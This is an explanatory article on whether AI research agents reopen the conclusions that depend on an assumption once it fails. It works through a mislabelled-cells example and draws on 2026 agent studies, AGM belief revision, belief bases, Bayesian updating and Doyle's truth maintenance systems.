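# Do AI research agents revisit old conclusions when a foundational assumption falls?

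## What it takes to revisit a conclusion

Research projects build conclusions on earlier conclusions, and ultimately on assumptions, such as that an instrument works or that a sample matches its label. When an assumption proves false, someone has to find out which conclusions depended on it and check them again. Human scientists do this with mixed success. AI systems now run their own research projects, some for months, and whether they revisit old conclusions when an assumption falls is a fairly new question. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026.

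### Research agents

A research agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that plans and runs research steps with tools and draws conclusions from the results. The software around the model is called the scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. In this loop, the scaffold formats a prompt, passes the model's requests to the tools, adds the results to the conversation, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. The model keeps nothing between sessions except what it learned in training, so if an agent appears to remember an experiment from an earlier session, it is because the prompt includes a record of it.

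How much this matters depends on how long the project runs. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had a single agent design an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. It submitted around 150 training jobs, tested roughly a hundred ideas one at a time, and kept a research log that served as its main memory. Every change that improved the network became part of the baseline for the next experiment, so later results depended on many earlier ones. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, drew on 26 agent projects across six scientific fields, each of which ran for weeks to months. Newer systems are designed to make it easier to build on earlier work. *Argus* (2026) describes one that carries accepted results and failed routes from one mission to the next, and *Epi* (2026) describes another that uses layered memory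 to resume old investigations. Carrying results forward is useful, but it also means that a mistake from the first week can affect all the conclusions the agent reaches in the eighth.

People could in principle revisit the conclusions themselves, and they still often intervene in the agents' work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But the volume of work is growing past what people can read. The same statement reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work on several fields of theory, and estimate that they would need months to fully review a few weeks' output. They found no major scientific error in the part they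 had checked. If a shared assumption in that output fell, though, it is hard to see who besides the agents would trace the consequences in reasonable time.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent is studying a compound that might work as a cancer drug. The setting is realistic enough. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a laboratory robot designed for drug discovery, and that the resulting system can choose questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results.

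The imaginary agent relies on two assumptions, A1 and A2, and has reached several conclusions. (The label C4 stays free for the result of the mouse experiment, which has not happened yet.)

| | Statement | Rests on | If A1 is false | If A2 is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The cells come from a breast tumour | The supplier's label | – | Stands |
| A2 | The plate reader, which measures cell growth, is calibrated | The last service report | Stands | – |
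| C1 | The compound halves the growth of these cells | A2 | Stands | Reopen |
| C2 | The compound slows breast cancer growth | C1 and A1 | Reopen | Reopen |
| C3 | The next step is a test in mice with breast tumours | C2 | Reopen | Reopen |
| C5 | Breast tumours carry the compound's target, the molecule it acts on | Separate tissue samples | Stands | Stands |

Now a DNA test shows that the cells came from a tumour in a different organ, a mistake that happens in real laboratories. A1 is false. C1 still holds because the compound did halve the growth of whatever was in the dish, and C5 still holds because it doesn't concern these cells. C2 has lost one of its two supports. C3 has lost its justification, even though the mouse plan doesn't mention cells. C2 and C3 are the dependent conclusions of A1 because their support includes it, directly for C2 and through C2 for C3.

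How an agent should revise a conclusion depends on how the conclusion was worded and what else supports it. If the agent had written "halves the growth of breast cancer cells" in its notes, as a busy researcher easily might, C1 would have contained A1 without listing it. The agent would then have had to separate the growth result from the assumption about cell type before it could keep the result. C2 has only one line of support, but if the agent had repeated the experiment in a second set of cells whose origin it had confirmed, C2 could have stood on that result alone. So after listing every conclusion that relied on A1, the agent also has to check what support each one still has.

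### Losing support and being refuted

Reopening a conclusion means treating it as unsettled and checking it again, which is different from declaring it false. The DNA test removes the reason for thinking that the compound works against breast cancer, but it gives no evidence that the compound fails.

Suppose the agent gave C2 a 10% chance before the cell experiment and 60% after it. Once the agent drops A1, its estimate should fall back to about 10%, perhaps a little higher, because a compound that slows one kind of tumour cell might well slow another. It should not fall to zero without different evidence, such as an experiment in which the compound did nothing to confirmed breast tumour cells.

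A real case from Sun and colleagues has the same structure. An agent found that a small language model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored zero on three groups of programming problems, and it proposed moving to a larger model. A senior researcher kept the small one. An audit later showed that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, so the zeros resulted from a scoring error. Nobody had yet shown whether the small model could solve the problems, so the right response was to fix the scorer and grade the answers again.

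### Four steps that can fail separately

To repair a project built on a false assumption, an agent has to notice that the assumption is false, identify the conclusions that depended on it, reconsider those conclusions, and then redo the work or change the plan.

It is easy to notice that an assumption has fallen if a person announces that the cells are the wrong ones, but much harder if the DNA report sits unread in a folder or the only sign is that the cells lack a protein they should have. Old notes can also mislead. In the scoring case, the progress note contained an unverified claim that earlier checks had ruled out a fault in the evaluation. When Sun and colleagues later gave the project's files to Claude Opus 5 and asked it to choose between the agent's plan and the researcher's, the model at first accepted that claim and sided with the agent.

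The most direct way to trace from A1 to C3 is to use a dependency record, a stored note of what each conclusion rests on. Without one, the agent has to reconstruct the links from whatever it wrote at the time, and often it wrote nothing. In another project in the same collection, on simulated cloth, the agent had fixed four of six physical parameters at zero in every run. Those four values had never been measured; the agent had copied the restriction from its own earlier runs until it looked like a rule. Such an assumption is hard to trace from because no entry in the record marks it as an assumption. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, envisages AI that maintains a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. That would help only partly, because it would connect the growth measurements to the idea they tested but leave out A1 unless someone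 had also written down where the cells came from.

A system can correctly trace which conclusions are affected and still fail to reopen them. Many systems split the work among roles, with one instance of a model planning, another running experiments and another writing. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026), which distils failures from the execution traces of one such system, points out that a lesson can remain in a long context without reaching the role that needs it. In the example, the planner might record that C2 is in doubt while the writer still reports in a summary that the compound slows breast cancer.

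The correction starts to take money and work at the last step, when the agent has to cancel the mice, or order confirmed cells and run the experiment again. Safdar and Saadeldin describe a stretch of their project in which the agent kept proposing small variations on its best design, and nearly all of them failed. The agent repeatedly acknowledged this in its log, with lines such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", and then proposed another small variation on the next turn. No assumption had fallen in that episode, so it is only a parallel, but it shows that an agent can write down the right diagnosis and then not act on it.

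Agents sometimes complete the whole sequence. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents ran a journal for one another's papers. The agent acting as editor warned of gaps between code and claims in three submissions. Less than two minutes later, another agent audited its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. This was about as easy as tracing gets, because the fault and the conclusion were in the same paper.

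Because the steps can fail separately, a good result on one is weak evidence about the rest. If researchers tell a model that A1 is false, they haven't tested whether it would notice that itself. If they end the experiment by asking the model whether C2 still holds, the result can't show whether an agent would have cancelled the mice.

An alternative to tracing is to recheck everything at regular intervals, which may be sensible for a project made of quick calculations. Safdar and Saadeldin's project used about 2,400 hours of processor time on specialised chips, and its longest single run took six days, so rechecking all of it after each surprise would not have been feasible.

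### Missed updates and needless withdrawals

An agent can make two opposite mistakes. In a missed update, it keeps a conclusion that has lost its support, for example by ordering the mice even after learning about the cells. In a needless withdrawal, it drops a conclusion whose support is intact, for example by also throwing out C5 because C5 is about breast tumours too.

Safdar and Saadeldin's project contains a clear case of an agent failing to revisit old conclusions. The agent had tuned its training settings on a small set of images with ten categories. When it moved to a larger network and a set with a hundred categories, it silently kept the old settings, including the decision to leave out mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images. Leaving mixup out had raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points at the small scale, but putting it back raised accuracy by 0.77 points at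 the larger one. The agent rechecked such decisions only after a person prompted it to. The assumption that failed, which the agent had never stated, was that what holds at one scale holds at the next.

Agents need more than a greater readiness to doubt. Sun and colleagues asked five models to choose between an agent's original plan and a researcher's correction in 248 research decisions, and then had each model reconsider its answer twice, with no hint about whether it had been right. The first reconsideration fixed 422 wrong choices and undid 302 right ones. The second fixed 264 and undid 305, so it did slightly more harm than good. These were choices between plans, in cases selected because the models' answers varied, so the rates don't carry over to fallen assumptions in general. But the pattern is what one would expect from a model that reconsiders without knowing which of its beliefs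 is no longer supported.

For the same reason, a test has to count both missed updates and unnecessary ones. When A1 falls, an agent that never revises anything handles C1 and C5 correctly and C2 and C3 wrongly, scoring two out of four. An agent that drops every conclusion handles C2 and C3 correctly and C1 and C5 wrongly, which is also two out of four if we generously count dropping a conclusion as reopening it. A test that counted only missed updates would give the second agent a perfect score.

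### Where a conclusion is stored

C2 may exist in several places at once, and a correction that reaches one of them need not reach the others.

C2 may be in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. If the training data included papers on the compound, the model can produce C2 without any file open. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents keep information over time, notes that nobody can delete a fact from the weights as they would delete a row from a database.

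C2 may also be in the current conversation, the text that the model can read at one time. Correcting it there is easy, since someone only has to type the correction. But the old statement remains in the text alongside the new one, and models tend to underuse material from the middle of long inputs. The correction is also lost when the session ends unless the agent has saved it.

Many scaffolds therefore add a memory store, a collection of notes that the agent can search later, usually by similarity of meaning. This works better for recall than for revision. A search for notes about the identity of the cells will find A1 but may well miss the plan for the mice, because the two notes have little in common. Ding and colleagues find that systems that replace a stored fact rarely re-examine the summaries and commitments derived from it. Of the 435 works they coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored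 information and 127 with updating it, but only 27 had any mechanism for rolling back, which means undoing the effects of a bad record.

Project files hold conclusions in a less visible form. These files (code, logs and results) and the agent's notes make up the project record, which the agent accumulates and reads back as it works. C2 might survive there only as a line in a settings file that names the breed of mouse, or as a default value in a script, and a search for the word "breast" would find neither. The four zeros in the cloth project were a conclusion of this sort.

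Finally, C2 may be in the published literature, where other people and other agents build on it. The paper withdrawn over leaked answers came from a community of 936 agents that shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. By Maier's account, those agents kept a ledger that tied 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. A reader can use such a ledger to check where a number came from. Finding every paper that relied on a fallen assumption is harder, because the reader has to search from a source to everything that depends on it, and many of those papers may never have mentioned the assumption.

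## What belief-revision theory requires

In the example of the mislabelled cells, common sense was enough to decide which conclusions to reopen. Researchers in belief revision, the formal study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when it learns something that conflicts with them, look for general rules behind such judgements. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory, called AGM after their initials, in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM and the work that grew out of it still form the core of the subject. AGM's rules are exact enough to check against the example, and they permit both missed updates and needless withdrawals.

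### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that is closed under logic, meaning K contains everything that follows from it. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. Such a set is infinite, so no real reasoner holds all of it in mind. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading it as everything the reasoner is committed to believing.

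The theory allows three operations on K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. It equals Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Gärdenfors (1992), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, illustrates contraction with a malfunctioning measuring instrument. The reasons for some beliefs turn out to be invalid, so those beliefs must be given up, and nothing replaces them. The agent would be in this situation if the service report on its plate reader (A2) proved worthless. The DNA test, by contrast, shows that A1 is false, so it calls for revision by ¬A1 ("not A1"). AGM defines revision in terms of the simpler operations using the Levi identity, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. To revise by ¬A1, the agent first contracts by A1 and then adds ¬A1. The contraction is the difficult part, and AGM requires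 it to satisfy six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | Applied to A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The remaining beliefs are again closed under logic |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K ÷ p | A1 goes |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | No new belief comes in |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If the agent never believed A1, nothing changes |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | The wording of A1 makes no difference |
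| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | If the agent puts A1 back, all its old beliefs return |

Revision also has six basic postulates. Closure and Extensionality carry over with * in place of ÷. Success now requires the reasoner to accept the new sentence (p ∈ K * p), and Consistency requires the result to be free of contradiction unless p contradicts itself. Inclusion keeps out anything that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and p together (K * p ⊆ K + p). Vacuity requires the reasoner to keep all its old beliefs if p doesn't conflict with them (if ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p).

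Success is the most controversial of these, since it requires the reasoner to believe every new input. An agent with one surprising DNA result might reasonably suspect a mix-up at the lab. Later theorists developed versions of revision that let the reasoner reject an input that isn't credible enough.

### Minimal change and entrenchment

Recovery is based on the idea that a reasoner should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. More than one choice can satisfy this principle. Suppose K consists of two unrelated beliefs, p and q, and the reasoner learns that they can't both be true. The reasoner can drop either p or q, and neither loss is smaller than the other.

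AGM handles this by collecting all the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence. A selection function picks the best of these subsets, and the reasoner keeps the sentences that appear in every chosen subset. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that the operations built this way are exactly those that satisfy the six postulates for contraction.

What counts as "best" is left open. Gärdenfors proposed a ranking of sentences by epistemic entrenchment, meaning how useful a belief is in inquiry or deliberation. The reasoner gives up the least entrenched beliefs first, so a law of nature, which explains a great deal, should usually outlast a single factual statement. If p < q means that q is more entrenched than p, the rule for contraction is that a belief q survives the removal of p exactly when p < (p ∨ q), where ∨ means "or". (The exception is when p is a logical truth,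 which nothing can remove.)

### What happens to C2

Now suppose the agent contracts by A1. It starts out believing A1 (the cells come from a breast tumour), C1 (the compound halves their growth) and C2 (the compound slows breast cancer growth). It also believes that if A1 and C1 are true, so is C2. A real inference from cells in a dish to a disease is weaker, but the strict version makes the logic easier to follow.

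The postulates don't require the agent to drop C2, though one would expect it to. K contains A1, so by closure it also contains "if C2, then A1". Together, C2 and that conditional imply A1, so the agent has to drop at least one of them to give up A1. Its entrenchment ranking determines which. Three outcomes are possible, depending on how firmly the agent holds two conditional beliefs about what follows if A1 is false.

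| The agent's firmer belief | After giving up A1 | After also accepting that A1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| "If A1 is false, C2 is true anyway" (A1 ∨ C2) | Keeps C2 | Keeps C2 |
| "If A1 is false, C2 is false too" (A1 ∨ ¬C2) | Drops C2 | Believes that C2 is false |
| Neither is firmer | Drops C2 | Has no view on C2 |

Only the bottom row treats C2 as reopened. An agent that uses the top row's ranking misses the update, and one that uses the middle row's ranking mistakes lost support for a refutation. The middle row's ranking is sometimes right, though. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) retells Gärdenfors's example of Oscar, who wears a hat when it rains. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing it, "no rain, no hat" is the firmer belief, and someone who learns that it is dry should conclude that Oscar is bareheaded. A drug, by contrast, can work even if the experiment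 that suggested it was worthless, so discrediting the experiment doesn't show that the drug fails.

So a suitable ranking gives the right answer, but someone has to supply it because the belief set can't. In classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its second part is, so C2 on its own implies the link from C1 and A1 to C2. K is therefore the same set whether the agent inferred C2 from the mislabelled cells or measured it separately in confirmed breast tumours. Only an agent with the separate measurement should keep C2, but nothing in K distinguishes the two cases. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, list among the standing criticisms of the theory that it has no way to mark where a belief came from. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, go further and argue that a successful account must use the arguments that support each belief, as well as the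 beliefs and the logical relations between them.

AGM equally allows a reasoner to give up too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reasoner that, whenever it learns something that contradicts its beliefs, discards them all and keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. This reasoner satisfies the postulates for revision. In the example, it would discard the calibration of the plate reader and the separate finding about breast tumours (C5) because of a label on some cells. Some theorists have therefore added conditions that protect beliefs irrelevant to the new information, where two sentences are relevant to each other if they share an elementary sentence. These conditions protect C5, but if A1 and C2 are themselves elementary sentences, they also protect C2, because nothing in the closed set links C2 to A1 any more.

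Recovery can restore beliefs whose source has been discredited. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had any child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, though only the novel supports them.

### Belief bases

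Sven Ove Hansson and others developed a repair in which the reasoner stores a belief base, a set of sentences that is not closed under logic. The base holds only what the reasoner believes independently. The reasoner derives its other beliefs from the base, and a derived belief disappears automatically when the base no longer implies it.

For the cell-line project, the base could contain:

- A1, A2 and C5;
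- the raw reading, that the plate reader showed half as much growth in the treated dishes;
- three links: the reading and A2 give C1; C1 and A1 give C2; C2 gives C3, the plan to test the compound in mice.

If the agent deletes A1, the reading and A2 still imply C1, so C1 stays, and so does C5. Nothing implies C2 or C3 any longer, so the agent loses both. Adding ¬A1 doesn't add the claim that C2 is false. If the agent deletes A2 instead, it loses C1, C2 and C3 and keeps C5. Both results match common sense. If the base also held a second experiment in confirmed cells, with its own link to C2, C2 would survive the loss of A1, as it should. Recovery doesn't hold for bases in general, so they also avoid the problem in the Cleopatra's children example.

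The repair works only if the base correctly records which beliefs are basic. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. They agree on everything until they learn that the party won't support the subsidy. Abe then still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

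A research agent that writes "the compound slows breast cancer" in its notes as a plain finding is in Abe's position, because it has made C2 a basic belief and deleting A1 won't remove it. The agent in the cloth project had copied the four parameters, set to zero, from run to run, and they had become basic in the same way. An agent can use a belief base to work out what to drop, but only if it recorded what each conclusion depended on when it drew it.

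### Revising more than once

A long project gets corrected repeatedly, but AGM barely covers repeated revision. Its basic postulates constrain each change separately and don't specify how the ranking should look afterwards. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates to constrain the new ranking. Here ⊢ means "implies" and ⊬ means "does not imply".

| Postulate | In words |
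|---|---|
| If q ⊢ p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | If a later report contains the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference |
| If q ⊢ ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q | If a later report contradicts the earlier one, the reasoner ends up as if the earlier one had never arrived |
| If K * q ⊢ p, then (K * p) * q ⊢ p | If q alone would lead to belief in p, it still does after the reasoner has learned p |
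| If K * q ⊬ ¬p, then (K * p) * q ⊬ ¬p | If q alone would not lead to rejecting p, it still does not after the reasoner has learned p |

Suppose the DNA lab reports that the cells are not from a breast tumour, then finds a week later that it tested the wrong vial and that the agent's cells are from a breast tumour after all. The rule for contradicting reports restores the original beliefs, including C2 and the mouse plan, which seems right. But if the first report also mentioned that the lab's freezer failed in March, the same rule makes the agent forget the failure, even though nobody has questioned it. This happens because a conjunction with one false part is false, so the correction contradicts the first report as a whole. Theorists have proposed many alternative schemes for repeated revision and disagree widely about their merits.

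A few approaches to belief revision apply the same fixed method to every belief set, however the reasoner arrived at it. But Almeida and Casals report that most require the reasoner to keep, from one revision to the next, some information about how it reached its current beliefs. An agent that condenses its log into a list of current findings discards that information.

### Whether to keep track of reasons

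These technical choices reflect an older disagreement about whether a reasoner should remember the reasons for its beliefs. On a foundations theory, a belief needs a current justification that leads back to basic beliefs without circularity. The reasoner drops the belief when the last such justification fails. On a coherence theory, a belief's origin doesn't matter, and the belief stays as long as it fits with the reasoner's other beliefs and there is no reason to reject it.

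The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence side in *Change in View* (1986). According to Feldman's (1989) review, Harman argues that people mostly can't remember their original justifications and shouldn't try to, because it would clutter their minds with information they don't need. He considers it absurd to demand such records, since people would then have to abandon most of their beliefs. Harman proposes instead that people should give up a belief for lack of support only when they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good.

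Harman drew on well-known experiments by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), reported in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. The two studies involved 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters gave them false feedback that they had done well or badly. Afterwards, the experimenters thoroughly explained that they had assigned the feedback at random in advance. Even so, participants' impressions of their own ability still substantially reflected the false feedback. In the second study, observers who had watched both the feedback and the explanation also held on to their impressions of the participants.

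Harman took such results to show that people don't keep track of the reasons for their beliefs, and so can't tell when new evidence has undermined one. That may well be true, although the experiment concerned a narrow kind of belief, about one's own or someone else's skill at an unfamiliar task. It is harder to conclude that keeping the belief is reasonable. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that it is irrational even on Harman's own theory, because the participants had learned that their reasons were no good, and Harman says people should give up a belief when they learn this.

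Gärdenfors also argued, in a passage Doyle quotes, that keeping track of the sources of beliefs is "intellectually extremely costly" and rarely worthwhile, because justifications are seldom withdrawn. Gärdenfors hoped to infer reasons from the entrenchment ranking instead, as in the case of Oscar's hat, so that separate records would be unnecessary.

Jon Doyle had a stake in the matter because he wrote a program in 1979 that stores the reasons for each belief. He answers the psychological point by saying that a useful program needn't think the way people do, and that people might prefer one that doesn't if it gives better results. He also points out that Gärdenfors never compared how much computation the two methods take. When each reason simply lists the beliefs it needs, the number of steps to update after a change grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. For a thousand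 beliefs, that is on the order of a billion steps, which is little work for a modern computer. With a fixed entrenchment ranking, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the base, and the reasoner must also update the ranking if it is to reflect new reasons.

Doyle also doubts that one can derive reasons from a ranking. The best definition available at the time counted p as a reason for q only if removing p would also remove q, so it missed cases in which q has two independent supports. This gap is serious for research, because scientists repeat experiments so that a conclusion will have more than one support.

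*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. A foundations theorist can imitate coherence by giving every belief the standing reason "nobody has challenged this". This equivalence doesn't help an agent that has lost the information either theory needs. The agent can't apply even Harman's rule to C2 unless it knows that the discredited label was its reason for C2.

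Feldman's position seems the most sensible for ordinary beliefs, because people often lose their original justification and acquire another. Feldman had forgotten how he first learned who was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected him lately. A belief that Sunday will be sunny has no such replacement justification if neither a forecast nor a record of reliability supports it. Schwarz makes a related case in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* for keeping beliefs after the evidence that supported them has faded. So an agent that can no longer see its raw data needn't drop every result. But once it learns that the cells were mislabelled, its general record of accuracy is no reason to keep C2, because it now has a specific reason to distrust how it reached C2.

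Harman's worry about clutter is much weaker for a research agent than for a person, because the agent can easily store its reasons and because assumptions do fail in research. The worry still has some force, since a model can read only so much text at once, but that is an argument for keeping the reasons in a file and looking them up when an assumption fails.

### Degrees of belief

So far beliefs have been all or nothing, while scientists usually hold conclusions with some degree of confidence. Take an agent that starts out more confident than the one in the earlier example. It thinks C2 is 90% likely if the cells come from a breast tumour and 30% likely if they don't, and it is 95% sure of the label. Its overall confidence in C2 is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

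P(C2) = P(C2 | A1) × P(A1) + P(C2 | ¬A1) × P(¬A1)
= 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.87

After the DNA test, the agent's confidence in A1 falls to 5%, and the same formula gives a confidence in C2 of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.33. C2 has gone from probable to doubtful, though no one has tested the compound again.

This calculation is valid only if the DNA test bears on C2 solely through A1, so that the two conditional probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, stay fixed while P(A1) changes. Often they change too. If the test shows that the cells came from an organ whose tumours carry the same target molecule as breast tumours, the experiment is still evidence about breast cancer, and the agent might raise the 0.3 to 0.5. P(C2) would then be 0.52. If the supplier turns out to mislabel many of its products and also supplied the compound, the 0.9 is in doubt as well.

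The agent also needs a source for the conditional probabilities. Feldman reports Harman's objection that updating of this kind leads to a "combinatorial explosion", because the reasoner needs prior probabilities for an enormous number of combinations of statements. For a hundred yes-or-no statements, about as many as the ideas tested in the ten-week image-recognition project, a complete assignment takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 numbers, or roughly 10³⁰. The usual solution is to store only how each statement depends on the few that bear on it directly. This makes the task manageable, but the agent must have recorded which statements depend on which.

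### Which assumption to blame

In the discussion above, the agent was told that A1 is false. More often, an agent learns that something is wrong without learning what. Suppose nobody had run the DNA test, the mouse experiment had gone ahead, and the tumours had grown as fast in the treated mice as in the untreated ones (C4). The agent had predicted otherwise, based on C2 and on the assumptions that the compound reached the tumours, the dose was high enough and the measurements were sound. C4 shows that C2 or at least one of these assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

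Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem, who described it for physics in 1906, and W. V. Quine, who extended it to beliefs in general in 1951. An agent with a belief base must remove at least one sentence from every minimal set that implies the failed prediction, but it may choose which to remove.

Entrenchment is supposed to guide that choice. According to Doyle, one belief could be more entrenched than another because it is more specific, more recent, of longer standing, more probable, or from a better authority. These criteria can conflict, and some don't rank every belief. Combining them into a single ranking is the same problem as combining voters' preferences into a collective ranking, and Arrow's theorem shows that no method can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

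With probabilities, an agent can doubt each belief to a different degree, but it may still doubt the wrong one most. As before, P(A1) = 0.95 and P(C2) = 0.87. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the compound reaches the tumours, independently of the rest. Suppose also that treated tumours grow more slowly exactly when the compound both works and reaches them. The prior probability of C4 is then 1 − 0.87 × 0.7, or about 0.39. By Bayes' rule, C4 lowers the agent's confidence that the compound reached the tumours from 0.70 to 0.23, and its confidence in C2 from 0.87 to 0.67. Its confidence in A1, which is false in this example, falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. An agent using these figures would reasonably investigate drug delivery first, and might spend a long time on that before thinking of testing the cells.

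## Programs that record the reasons for beliefs

Several years before AGM, researchers at MIT wrote programs that kept the kind of records Harman and Gärdenfors would later consider too demanding to keep. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes one of the first, which deduces new facts about an electrical circuit from earlier ones. The program attaches a justification to each deduced fact, listing the earlier facts and the rule used to deduce it. Sussman (1977), in *Electrical Design*, explained why a designer would want this. If people solve hard problems by drafting an almost-right plan and then removing its bugs, they need to know exactly which assumptions each result depends on.

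Jon Doyle moved the record-keeping into a separate component, the truth maintenance system, which he published in 1979. In *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of the work that followed, McAllester (1990) considers this separation more important than any particular mechanism. Another component, the problem solver, contains the subject knowledge and draws the inferences. It reports each inference to the truth maintenance system, which stores it and works out which beliefs currently have support. In the cell-line example, the research agent would be the problem solver.

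### Nodes, justifications and labels

Doyle's system represents each statement as a node. Each justification for a node has two lists: an in-list of nodes that must be believed for the justification to be valid, and an out-list of nodes that must not be believed. The system labels a node IN if at least one of its justifications is valid, and OUT otherwise. OUT means only that the system has no current reason to believe the statement. The statement's negation has its own node, which may also be OUT.

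The out-list makes it possible to believe something by default, such as that the cells come from a breast tumour unless something shows that the supplier's label is wrong. Doyle reserves the word "assumption" for a node that currently depends on such a default. The example then looks like this:

| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| A1: the cells come from a breast tumour | Supplier's label | W1 |
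| A2: the plate reader is calibrated | Service report | W2: the plate reader is faulty |
| C1: the compound halves the growth of these cells | Growth readings, A2 | – |
| C2: the compound slows breast cancer growth | C1, A1 | – |
| C3: the next step is a test in mice | C2 | – |
| C5: breast tumours carry the compound's target | Tissue samples | – |
| W1: the supplier's label is wrong | DNA result | V: the lab tested the wrong vial |

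The label, the service report, the readings and the tissue samples are premises, which need no support and are always IN. At first there is no DNA result, so W1 is OUT, and A1, C1, C2 and C3 are all IN.

When the DNA result arrives, W1 becomes IN. W1 is on A1's out-list, so A1's only justification fails and A1 goes OUT. C2 depends on A1, so it goes OUT, and C3 then goes OUT too. C1 and C5 don't depend on A1, so they keep their labels. The statement that the compound does *not* slow breast cancer stays OUT because it has no justification. The system has therefore reopened C2 without treating it as refuted, which AGM could do only with a suitable entrenchment ranking.

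The system also keeps the justifications of nodes that are OUT. If the lab admits a week later that it tested the wrong vial, V becomes IN, W1 goes OUT, and A1, C2 and C3 return without anyone repeating the reasoning. A freezer failure mentioned in the same lab report would have its own node and stay IN, whereas the rule for contradicting reports would make the agent forget it.

### Circular support

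Suppose the agent rereads its log, sees that the project has moved on to mice, and notes this as a further reason to think that the compound works. C3 now supports C2, and C2 supports C3. When A1 falls, the system could label both IN without violating any justification, because each would support the other. It could equally label both OUT.

Doyle's system therefore accepts only well-founded support, which leads back to premises or defaults without circularity. When A1 goes OUT, the system removes the labels from everything downstream of A1, then relabels a node IN only if it can build up to that node from beliefs that are still IN. It can't reach C2 or C3 this way, so both go OUT. Circular support is a realistic danger, since the agent in the cloth project similarly treated its own earlier runs as a reason.

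### Tracing a contradiction back to assumptions

The same records help when the agent learns that something is wrong but not what, as when the mouse experiment fails (C4) and nobody has run the DNA test. The agent had predicted slower tumour growth from C2 and the assumption that the compound reaches the tumours (A3). It tells the system that the prediction and C4 can't both be true. The system traces the justifications back from the conflict to the assumptions A1, A2 and A3. It picks one to reject and makes it OUT by adding a justification for a node on its out-list. The search doesn't reach C5, because the prediction didn't depend on it.

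Stallman and Sussman named this method dependency-directed backtracking. A simpler method undoes the most recent choice first, whether or not it contributed to the failure. Johan de Kleer, of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, compares the methods on a small puzzle in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). The puzzle has three unknowns, each either 0 or 1, and every value requires a long calculation. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations, and undoing the most recent choice first takes 14. A program that keeps its earlier results and records which choices caused each failure can avoid eight of those 14.

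Backtracking reduces the number of assumptions that could be wrong, but it doesn't solve the Duhem–Quine problem, because the system may still reject A3 when A1 is the false assumption.

### Labelling beliefs with sets of assumptions

De Kleer developed his version after frustrating work on programs that reason about circuits, including one that looks for faults. That program assumes each component works and predicts how the circuit should behave. When a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one component the prediction depends on must be faulty. To choose the next measurement well, the program has to track the assumptions behind each prediction and hold several conflicting predictions at once. Doyle's system keeps only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so an agent couldn't easily use it to compare what follows if A1 is false with what follows if A3 is false.

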